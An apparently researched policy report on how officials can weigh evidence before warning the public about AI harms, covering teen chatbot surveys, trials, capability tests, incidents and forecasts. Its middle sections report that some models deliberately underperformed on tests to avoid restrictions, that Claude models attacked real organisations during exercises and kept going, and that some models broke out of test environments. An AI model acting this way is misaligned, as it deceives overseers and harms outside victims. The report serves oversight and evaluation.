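In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% a year earlier. Most of these users had told nobody about doing so. Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) adds that the survey had 1,009 respondents and that the 19.2% represents about 8.2 million people. Of those who had sought advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

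This is good evidence of how many young people a warning would concern, but much weaker evidence of benefit, because the researchers could not assess the safety or quality of the advice (AJMC, 2026). Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, and a teenager may be grateful for a reply that puts her off seeing a doctor. Still, officials shouldn't dismiss what young people say about their own experience. Some of those who told nobody may have had no one else they were willing to ask, and a warning simply to stop could leave them without help.

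Other surveys produce very different numbers because they ask about different things. Common Sense Media counts three in four teenagers as using AI for companionship, which it defines to include emotional support. The National Academy of Medicine reports that 13% of under-18s have sought mental health advice from a chatbot. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) explains that most of this use looks like everyday emotional conversation, not an explicit request for help. Officials who quote any of these figures should also state the survey question.

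Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who testified to the US Senate for the APA (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein, 2025), has since surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state. SmarterArticles reports that between two and four pupils in a typical classroom would rather interact with an AI than another child. As with social media, a single survey can't show whether chatbots draw children away from friends or whether children with few friends turn to chatbots.

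### From a company's percentage to a number of people

Chatbot companies can see distress that surveys miss. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

Counting users instead of messages can make a problem look more common. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, because even people in a crisis send many ordinary messages. The number of people is the better figure for a warning. Multiplying the weekly 1.2 million by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will appear in more than one week. The figure also covers all ages and countries, so it doesn't show how many were teenagers.

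Some of the 1.2 million flagged users may not have been suicidal. When software searches for something rare, even a tiny error rate produces many false matches. Suppose that 0.10% of users express suicidal intent, and the software detects nine in ten of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and 40% of those flagged, or 480,000 people, would not have expressed suicidal intent. These error rates are invented, and officials should ask the company for the real ones.

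Even a perfect count could not show how the chatbot affected these people. The table gives three hypothetical cases for a group of 100,000 users.

| What the chatbot does | Suicidal users the company counts | Number if the same people had no chatbot | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes some of the distress | 150 | 100 | 50 more |
| Only reveals distress | 150 | 150 | None |
| Relieves some of the distress | 150 | 200 | 50 fewer |

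The company sees 150 in every row. To find out which row is correct, researchers need the figure in the third column, which they can't get from the company's logs because people without a chatbot have no conversations to search. They would have to measure distress another way, such as with a questionnaire or hospital records, and use the same measure for similar people with and without access to a chatbot.

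A randomised trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 150 and 100 cases per 100,000. University researchers can rarely recruit that many people, but a large chatbot company could. The company could not ethically give distressed teenagers a version it believed to be dangerous, but it could introduce a new response to distress for some randomly chosen users a month before the rest, and let outside researchers compare the two groups. The comparison could show the company and officials whether that safeguard works, though it would not test the chatbot as a whole.

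### Randomised trials of chatbots

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Cathy Mengying Fang and others, ran the best-known trial of everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned nearly 1,000 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei (2025) cited the trial in testimony to Congress.

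People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because people were assigned to these groups at random, the topics probably caused these differences. The more widely quoted result is that people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result is only an association, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Lonely people may have chatted more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

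The evidence of benefit is strongest for products designed as treatment. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Participants' expectations may explain part of the difference, as in the social media trials.

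Older research points the same way. In the National Academies' *Digital Tools for Youth Mental Health Leadership Summit* (2026), Schueller describes more than 30 years of evidence that internet and mobile programmes can help with depression, anxiety and sleep disorders. But these results don't show that ChatGPT or a companion app is helpful or safe for young people.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the field in November 2026 in *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*. The review reports that the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that their products have an FDA designation for faster review, which parents could easily mistake for approval. Some companies say they have run randomised trials or are running them. Experts told the GAO that the field needs more high-quality studies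 and that it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot.

None of this evidence tests the population claim for teenagers. The OpenAI and MIT trial and the Therabot trial both enrolled adults, and four weeks is too short to show what happens to a child who grows up confiding in a chatbot.

### Planning better studies of teenagers

In October 2026, researchers and campaigners met at the University of North Carolina for the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition. AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes the participants as psychologists and civil society leaders. According to SmarterArticles, they agreed on seven areas in urgent need of research:

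- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotions and identity
- dependence on chatbots
- knowledge and information
- child and adolescent development

Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and partner in the event, told the conference that "we are in a public health emergency". She may be right, but officials can't cite the agenda as evidence that the harm has occurred, because it lists what researchers still need to find out. The coalition describes its own literature review as a joint effort of research and advocacy. It was still called the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition when Fairplay (2026), another campaign group, announced the coalition's launch in February. Dropping "Harms" was sensible, because a group that sets out to document harms is less likely to notice benefits.

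Mansfield and colleagues also think social media researchers too often treated one technology as the single cause of a complicated problem, sometimes by plotting rates of mental illness against the arrival of the smartphone. For AI, they suggest starting with interviews and observation to learn what young people do with it. They warn especially against asking teenagers how many hours they spend on AI.

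They also recommend that researchers draw a diagram of the suspected causes before analysing any data. Suppose that loneliness leads teenagers to chatbots and also makes them depressed, while late-night chatting makes them sleep less, which makes them more depressed. Researchers should adjust for loneliness, because it is a confounder. They should not adjust for sleep if they want the chatbot's total effect, because lost sleep is one of the ways the chatbot does harm, and adjusting for it would remove that part of the effect. The diagram also shows when to measure each factor. If researchers first ask about loneliness after a year of chatbot use, the chatbot may already have made the teenagers more or less lonely.

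A useful study could recruit children of 11 or 12, before most of them use a chatbot regularly, record their loneliness, mood and sleep, and follow them for several years. Mansfield's team proposes that users exercise their legal right to a copy of their data and donate it, so that researchers can see the conversations without a company's permission. The researchers would also need to record which chatbot, and which version of it, each child used.

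The Child Mind Institute, an American children's mental health charity, is developing ways to measure young people's mental health both while they use chatbots and over time. The OpenAI Foundation supports the project, so officials who use the results should ask who controls the data and whether the researchers can publish unwelcome findings. Greene-Sanders suggests Congress could pay for long-term studies itself.

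## Assessing severe AI harms before there are victims to count

Comparing a product's users with non-users can't give advance warning of a sudden disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, a pathogen that a novice makes with a chatbot's help, or an AI system that nobody can switch off. A large attack or an epidemic would also harm both groups, so researchers would lack a comparison group even afterwards.

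### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose experts disagree about whether the yearly chance of a disastrous AI-assisted attack is 2% or 0.1%. Five years without an attack would be 90% likely if the higher figure is right and 99.5% likely if the lower one is. An official who initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 48% chance after five years without an attack. This calculation assumes the danger stays constant, but companies release more capable models every few months.

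*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, even though nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch. A short record without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger. The example is also biased, because people remember Challenger for exploding, and plenty of machines that work nine times go on to work hundreds of times.

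Monitoring public complaints does not provide enough evidence to assess severe harms that haven't happened yet. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used AI to search 5.7 million Reddit posts and found about 575,000 that described harms or worries connected with AI. This method can detect some new harms, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, faster than a formal study can. But users can report only harms they have noticed, and their fear of a catastrophe is not evidence that one is coming.

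Officials therefore have to rely on substitutes:

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A model can do a dangerous task under test conditions | The test differs from real use, or the model recognises it |
| Demonstrated software flaw | An attack works | The attack may need conditions that are rare outside the laboratory |
| Incident or near miss | A failure can happen in the real world | Early explanations are wrong, and nobody knows the rate |
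| Developer's report | The company found particular events | The company chooses what to look for and what to publish |
| Expert forecast | What informed people expect | The experts share assumptions and have no record on similar questions |

### Tests of what a model can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The model evidently has knowledge that a weapon-maker would want. But a novice with that knowledge would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill.

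Uplift studies come closer to measuring the real danger by comparing how well people do a task with an AI model and with only the internet. Weapons treaties and security laws restrict this research, so researchers usually test harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one by Anthropic found that a model without its safeguards gave substantial help.

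The early studies were small, so their results were less reassuring than they seemed. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete a task with the model, and 6 of 40 complete it without. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 33. The researchers would report no statistically significant effect, even though the model might have doubled the success rate.

A model can score too high on a test if its training data included the questions, or too low if the testers didn't bring out its full abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, outsiders have reportedly gotten some models to hack better than they did in pre-release tests by giving them better tools.

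A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. During one such test, o3's written reasoning mentioned a scenario in which a model would "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection".

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is usually better evidence than a low one. A model that completes a dangerous task without having seen the answer can do that task, whereas a model that fails may have lacked only the right tools. When developers say they "could not rule out" that a model would help novices make weapons, they are describing the limits of their tests, and officials should not treat this as a finding that the model does help.

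The US government has already acted on capabilities alone. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, the government asked it to limit a preview to "trusted partners" to allow time for assessments. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, add that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. But the White House has chosen not to publish its framework for evaluating such models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell which test results would lead to a restriction, or whether every company faces the same standard.

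### Flaws that someone has demonstrated

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

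Five days after the fixes for the PHP flaws came out, nobody had reported mass exploitation. A warning was still justified, because a working attack is the strongest evidence available before there are victims. Others can repeat it, and it doesn't depend on predictions. But it doesn't show how many sites are in danger. An official who warned that 70% of websites were vulnerable would be assuming that the flaws worked on every version and configuration of PHP.

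The lack of mass PHP2Shell attacks in the days afterwards could mean that site owners installed the fixes in time or that the danger was smaller than people feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The decoys work rather like the untreated group in a trial. The attacks on them show that owners who ignored the fixes were taking a real risk, but a few decoys can't show how many of those owners would have become victims.

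Officials sometimes can't show the public the demonstration. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some of the encryption now in use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption.

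The two messages can be consistent. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later. Better encryption next year won't protect a file that a spy copied this year, so delay can cause harm even if nobody can read the file yet.

The authorities kept the details of the discoveries confidential, according to Radar Digital's *NSA warns of AI threat to current cryptography* (2026). Publishing them might have helped attackers, but withholding them left readers to guess what had been found. The headline of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) went well beyond the official statement, although Tangermann acknowledged in the article that no AI company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. Eight technology companies supported the upgrade,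 but their support is not independent confirmation if some of them supplied the evidence. In such cases, officials could ask outside cryptographers to check the evidence in confidence, then publish the cryptographers' names and whether they agree with the warning.

### Incidents and the companies that report them

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected.

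In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. This was a near miss in that the damage could have been far greater, but it did have victims.

The incidents show that a model working alone for many hours can attack real systems, and that a scientific review can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there were no reports of general-purpose AI carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems that January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August.

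Nobody can calculate a useful rate from these incidents, which involved seven separate runs of the models. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found six of the runs, a rate of one in 23,500. It eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, which puts the rate for all seven runs at one in 69 million. An official could choose either figure, depending on whether they wanted to alarm or reassure people, but neither would apply to ordinary users, who don't instruct the model to carry out a cyberattack.

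The cause of an incident is often harder to establish than the incident itself. In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, in which Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. Anthropic cautioned in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the account reflected its "current understanding".

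Anthropic's researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident, after editing the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way that justified continuing and had been reckless about the harm. It also regretted inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. An official who had repeated the July explanation would have told the public that the main problem was a faulty set-up. Reporting what the models did and leaving the cause open would have been safer.

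Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When the company later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may be a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet.

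All of these findings depend on what a company chose to look for and publish. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does describe how people misused Claude, for purposes ranging from fraud to biological misuse. But it covers operations that the company detected and stopped, so it can't show how much misuse went unnoticed. Officials should avoid warning only about the companies that disclose their failures, because this would reward the others for silence.

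Outside evidence is a stronger basis for a warning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, so the problem isn't limited to one company. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff.

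### Forecasts by experts who disagree

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil took part in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work.

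In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world. They say the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them.

These experts disagree, but they are also answering different questions. Christiano was discussing a takeover and gave no number, so "high" might mean 10% or 60%. Erdil was estimating when AI will reach certain capabilities, and someone could accept those dates and still expect a takeover in the 2040s. Kapoor and his co-authors mainly discuss how society should respond.

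Officials can make such views easier to compare by asking experts for the steps behind them. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them against people's intentions, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Suppose one expert gives these conditions probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives a 20% risk. Another expert's estimates of 20%, 10% and 50% give a 1% risk. The two agree about deployment, so more research on it would do little to resolve their disagreement. Evidence like Anthropic's on whether models act recklessly when they have the chance might bring them closer.

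Forecasts from many experts are weaker evidence if the experts share assumptions. If 20 experts extrapolate from the same trend in the same few papers, and half the variation in their errors comes from what they share, their average is only about as reliable as that of two independent experts (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). Adding another hundred such experts would barely help. Officials should therefore look for forecasters who use different methods and ask them what would change their minds.

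Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such risks. In their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." This is a strong objection to putting a precise probability of takeover in an official warning, but a weaker objection to preparing for a takeover, because a lack of data is no reason to think the probability is low.

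### What an official may say on incomplete evidence

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is most acute for severe harms, because early action may entrench measures that don't work, while conclusive evidence may arrive too late to protect anyone. The International AI Safety Report does not resolve the dilemma, since it makes no policy recommendations and covers evidence only up to December 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing interim updates because a yearly report could not keep up.

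Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more proof. But by 1965 there were studies of smokers who had already fallen ill, and no comparable studies exist for an AI-assisted pandemic. Casper and colleagues argue, more usefully, that a lack of evidence is a reason to gather it. A warning could help by naming the tests that officials want and the companies that have not supplied the results.

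Averaging experts' estimates would be a mistake because it hides disagreement that the public needs to know about. If one expert puts the probability at 50% and another at 2%, the average is 26%, which neither believes. It would be just as misleading to write that "experts warn of an AI takeover" without mentioning those who doubt it, or to treat the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety.

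In late 2026, an official could truthfully tell hospitals and power companies that AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The official could add that some leading researchers saw a high risk of losing control of AI within three years, while others thought this implausible or expected the necessary capabilities much later. No existing method could settle the question, and the official could say so. The official could then advise them to install security fixes quickly, keep backups offline and practise working without computers. This would leave a hospital better prepared for attacks by ordinary criminals, even if the researchers who saw a high risk turned out to be wrong.

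## Estimating what a warning will change and what a mistaken one costs

Before officials warn families about chatbots, they need to estimate what families will do in response. A hospital that keeps its backups offline loses little if the attack it was warned about never comes, but a lonely teenager who gives up a chatbot may lose much more.

A warning helps only if people notice it, believe it and change what they do, and if the change leaves them better off. Suppose 10,000 teenagers in a city use a companion chatbot every day. If 60% hear a warning, half of those believe it and a third of the believers stop using the chatbot, then 1,000 teenagers stop. If the chatbot was causing 5 extra cases of low mood per 100 users, and stopping reverses the damage, the warning relieves 50 cases. If the chatbot was preventing 2 cases per 100, the warning causes 20. Either way, another 2,000 teenagers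 believe the warning but keep using the chatbot, so they are no safer and may be more worried.

### What people did after earlier advisories

The clearest before-and-after figures concern alcohol. In September 2024, 40% of American adults said in a survey that regular drinking increases the risk of cancer. The Surgeon General issued an advisory on this risk in January 2025, and about a month later the figure was 56%, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Awareness grows of cancer risk from alcohol consumption* (2025). The change came mostly from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 40% to 26%, while the share who thought alcohol had no effect fell only from 20% to 16%.

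The gain lasted at least a year. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Awareness of alcohol-cancer link holds steady despite omission* (2026) puts belief in the link at 53% in February 2026. *U.S. adults favor simple alcohol guidance* (2026), from a different pollster, NORC, puts it at 47% two months later. Because results can differ between pollsters, officials should use the same survey before and after a warning.

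There is much less evidence that people drank less. In the 2025 survey, 48% of adults had heard of a recent report on alcohol and health. Of these, 29% said they would be less likely to accept a drink, 61% said it would make no difference and 9% said they would be more likely to accept one. The net shift is 20% of those who had heard of a report, or about 10% of all adults, and it reflects people's predictions about their own behavior rather than what they drank.

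The 2023 advisory on social media had less room to change minds. *Reactions to the U.S. Surgeon General's Advisory on Social Media* (Stern, 2023) found two months after its release that people were already convinced that social media affects the young, mostly for the worse. In a summary of the advisory, HHS asked parents to set up tech-free zones at home and teenagers to limit their time on platforms. An evaluation would have had to compare how many families did so with how many similar families did so without hearing the advice.

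The available surveys show trends but can't isolate the advisory's effect. According to Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health*, the share of American teenagers who thought social media mostly harmed people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in 2024. The advisory may have contributed, but so may Haidt's book and Murthy's call for warning labels, both from 2024. The share who said they spent too much time on social media fell from 36% in 2022 to 27% in 2023, then rose to 45% in 2024. The 2023 survey took place in September and October, several months after the advisory (Pew Research Center, 2025), so the initial fall is the opposite of what the advisory would be expected to produce. The share who said they had cut back rose from 39% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, but this can't show the advisory's effect either, because there is no earlier figure for comparison.

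The office's influence is easier to see in legislation. After Murthy's 2024 call, 42 state attorneys general asked Congress for warning labels, and four states have passed laws requiring them. California's label begins with the words "The Surgeon General has warned". These are real consequences, but teenagers still have to notice the labels and benefit from them.

### Warning labels, posters and pauses

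Teenagers can overlook a label directly in front of them. In *A Qualitative Study of How Teens in Washington State Make Sense of Cannabis Edibles Warning Labels and Packaging*, most participants did not mention the warnings until a moderator asked them to look closely. The people who need a warning least can also be the most likely to believe it. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels* reports that after the United States introduced its alcohol label in 1989, more final-year high school students noticed the label and knew the risks, but those who drank less were more likely to believe it.

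Labels can still affect choices. In an online experiment with 2,202 American adolescents, 77% of those who saw no health warning chose a sugary drink, compared with 61% to 65% of those who saw one. *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters v. control posters were associated with reductions* describes this experiment and also reports that Guatemalan adolescents bought fewer sugary drinks when school stores displayed warning posters. The Guatemalan result is more convincing because the pupils were spending money.

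Tobacco warnings have a longer record. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Warning labels could help regulate social media*, their direct effect on smoking is limited and they work best as part of a wider strategy. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), Brewer, Hall and colleagues put either picture or text warnings on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of those with pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text, but only 5.7% and 3.8%, respectively, had stopped for at least the final week. Because both groups had warnings, the trial measures the advantage of pictures over text, not the whole effect of a label.

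Trials of social media warning labels have not yet measured behaviour. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 each saw 15 messages on a mock Instagram page and rated how much each one reduced their desire to use social media and increased their awareness of harm. Warnings about depression, anxiety and overall mental health scored highest.

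HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens, young adults* (2026) reports that the warnings scored 0.32 to 0.62 higher than a control message about seat belts, which nobody would expect to discourage Instagram use. A message suggesting a break from the screen is a fairer comparison. The health warnings scored only 0.16 to 0.30 higher than that message, except for a warning about addiction, which scored just 0.07 higher. The researchers plan to test actual use next.

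Persuasive wording may also go beyond the evidence. One message stated that social media "causes sleep problems", a causal claim that surveys showing only an association can't support.

A Danish experiment measured social media use, though it tested pauses instead of health warnings. For six weeks, 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 faced small interruptions, such as a six-second wait with a calming animation before an app opened. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports that daily activity fell by 31% to 36% from an average of 3 hours 19 minutes, which would save more than an hour a day. The teenagers closed the app in 13% to 28% of their attempts to open it, and were as satisfied with social media as before. The experiment was randomised, according to the preprint *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*.

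This suggests that a pop-up warning might work mainly by making people wait. Researchers could test this by giving some users a warning, others a blank pause of the same length and the rest nothing. The Danish result is not a good guide to the effect of California's label, however, because the Danish pauses appeared in every session. Tech Policy Press' *State-mandated social media warning labels open new front in battle* explains that California's label would appear at a minor's first login each day, for ten seconds unless the user dismisses it, and again in a larger form after three hours.

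### The antidepressant warning

The most disputed case of a warning that may have backfired is the FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants for young people. In October 2003, the FDA first warned that the drugs might be linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in under-18s. A year later it announced the boxed warning, its strongest kind, and in 2007 it extended the warning to people under 25.

The evidence of the hazard was unusually good. Different trials had recorded suicidal events in different ways, so the FDA had experts at Columbia University reclassify them without knowing which patients had taken the drug. In 23 randomised trials, some unpublished, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77), according to *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020). An FDA analysis quoted in *Antidepressant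 Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives a relative risk of 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98). If 2 in 100 patients on the placebo had such thoughts or behaviour, a relative risk of 1.95 would mean about 4 in 100 on the drug.

Nobody in the trials died by suicide. But most trials excluded people who were actively suicidal, and clinicians saw the participants often, so Spielmans and colleagues caution that ordinary patients might not be as safe.

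The FDA's warnings about pediatric antidepressants were meant to get doctors to watch young patients more closely. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and reviewed the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence of this. Several found that young people received less mental health care. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did suicides. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the team's conclusion that the warnings may now do more harm than good.

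Spielmans and colleagues had already criticized some of the best-known research behind this conclusion. In 2007, Robert Gibbons and his co-authors blamed the boxed warning for a rise in American youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. Spielmans's team objects that the box appeared only in October 2004, that suicides barely changed in 2005, and that the study ignored everything else that affects suicide. The last two objections are serious, but the first is weaker than it looks because the FDA had begun warning a year before the box appeared.

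A later study, led by Christine Lu, used drug poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts. Lu's team had cited earlier work by two researchers to support that choice. Those researchers replied that drug poisonings were a poor guide to suicide attempts, and that five other studies had found no increase in attempts or suicides. Antidepressant use in Lu's study also changed by less than one percentage point.

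That small change limits how much harm untreated depression could have done. In a population of a million teenagers, one percentage point is 10,000 people. If suicide attempts rose by 500 and lost prescriptions were the only cause, then one in 20 of the people who went without the drugs attempted suicide because of it. This is conceivable if they were severely ill, but unlikely if most had mild depression. Soumerai's team can answer that the warnings also reduced visits to doctors and diagnoses, so more people may have lost care than lost prescriptions.

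Spielmans and colleagues cite more recent American data in which antidepressant use and youth suicide rose together. These data have the same weakness as the studies those researchers criticise, because a general decline in young people's mental health could have increased both.

The trials are therefore much stronger evidence of the hazard than the later studies are that the warning caused deaths. Researchers on both sides also have a stake in the answer. Lu co-wrote Soumerai's review, and Wayne Goodman, who chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning, co-wrote a commentary praising Spielmans's team. In *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) do acknowledge that most of the evidence about the warning's consequences is correlational.

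An accurate warning could still have done damage if it frightened families away from treatment without making doctors more watchful. The FDA could have learned much sooner whether doctors were complying if it had arranged to measure how closely they monitored patients before and after the warning. Officials who tell parents to watch for signs of distress in a child who uses a chatbot should likewise plan to check whether parents do so and whether children stop confiding in anyone.

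### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Officials often fear that one mistaken warning will lead people to ignore the next. The best evidence comes from tornadoes, because forecasters issue many warnings and soon learn which were wrong. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, even after adjusting for other differences.

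In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents also had little idea what the rate was. The casualty data that Simmons and Sutter used are a better measure than people's own accounts of what they do, but casualties may also reflect local differences that Simmons and Sutter did not capture. Repeated false alarms probably reduce response in some circumstances, but a large loss of trust is not certain.

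A false warning about chatbots could damage trust less or more than a false tornado warning. Families know by the evening whether a tornado came, but researchers may argue for a decade about whether a chatbot harmed anyone, so many people would never learn that the warning was false. Those who do learn may conclude that the office was biased and distrust it on other subjects too. The alcohol figures are mildly reassuring, because the office that issued a disputed advisory about social media in 2023 still changed many people's minds about alcohol in 2025. But the evidence linking alcohol to cancer was much stronger, so this does not show what happens after repeated mistakes.

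### Costs of a mistaken chatbot warning and of silence

Officials should list the costs of both errors in the same terms, or they will tend to notice only the error they already fear.

| What is at stake | A warning about a chatbot that does no harm | Silence about a chatbot that does harm | What officials could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for isolated teenagers | Some lose a listener and tell nobody else | Some rely on bad advice or put off treatment | Whom teenagers turn to, and how they feel |
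| Choice of product | Some move to a less safe chatbot | Users stay, and the company has less reason to make repairs | Use of each product, and its safety test results |
| Family life | Parents and children quarrel over a harmless habit | Parents don't know what to ask about | Quarrels and open conversations, by survey |
| Attention to other causes | Schools and parents overlook bullying or poor sleep | Clinicians overlook the chatbot | Staff time, referrals and what clinicians ask |
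| Trust in officials | People discount the next warning | People feel that officials abandoned them | Trust and response over several years |

Young people who stop using chatbots because of a warning could lose considerable help. In RAND's survey, most of the young people who sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody. In Pew's 2024 survey, 52% of teenagers said they would feel highly comfortable talking to a parent about their mental health and 48% to a friend, but only 31% to a therapist and 12% to a teacher. Advising teenagers to see a therapist instead therefore offers most of them help they may not want, even where a therapist is available.

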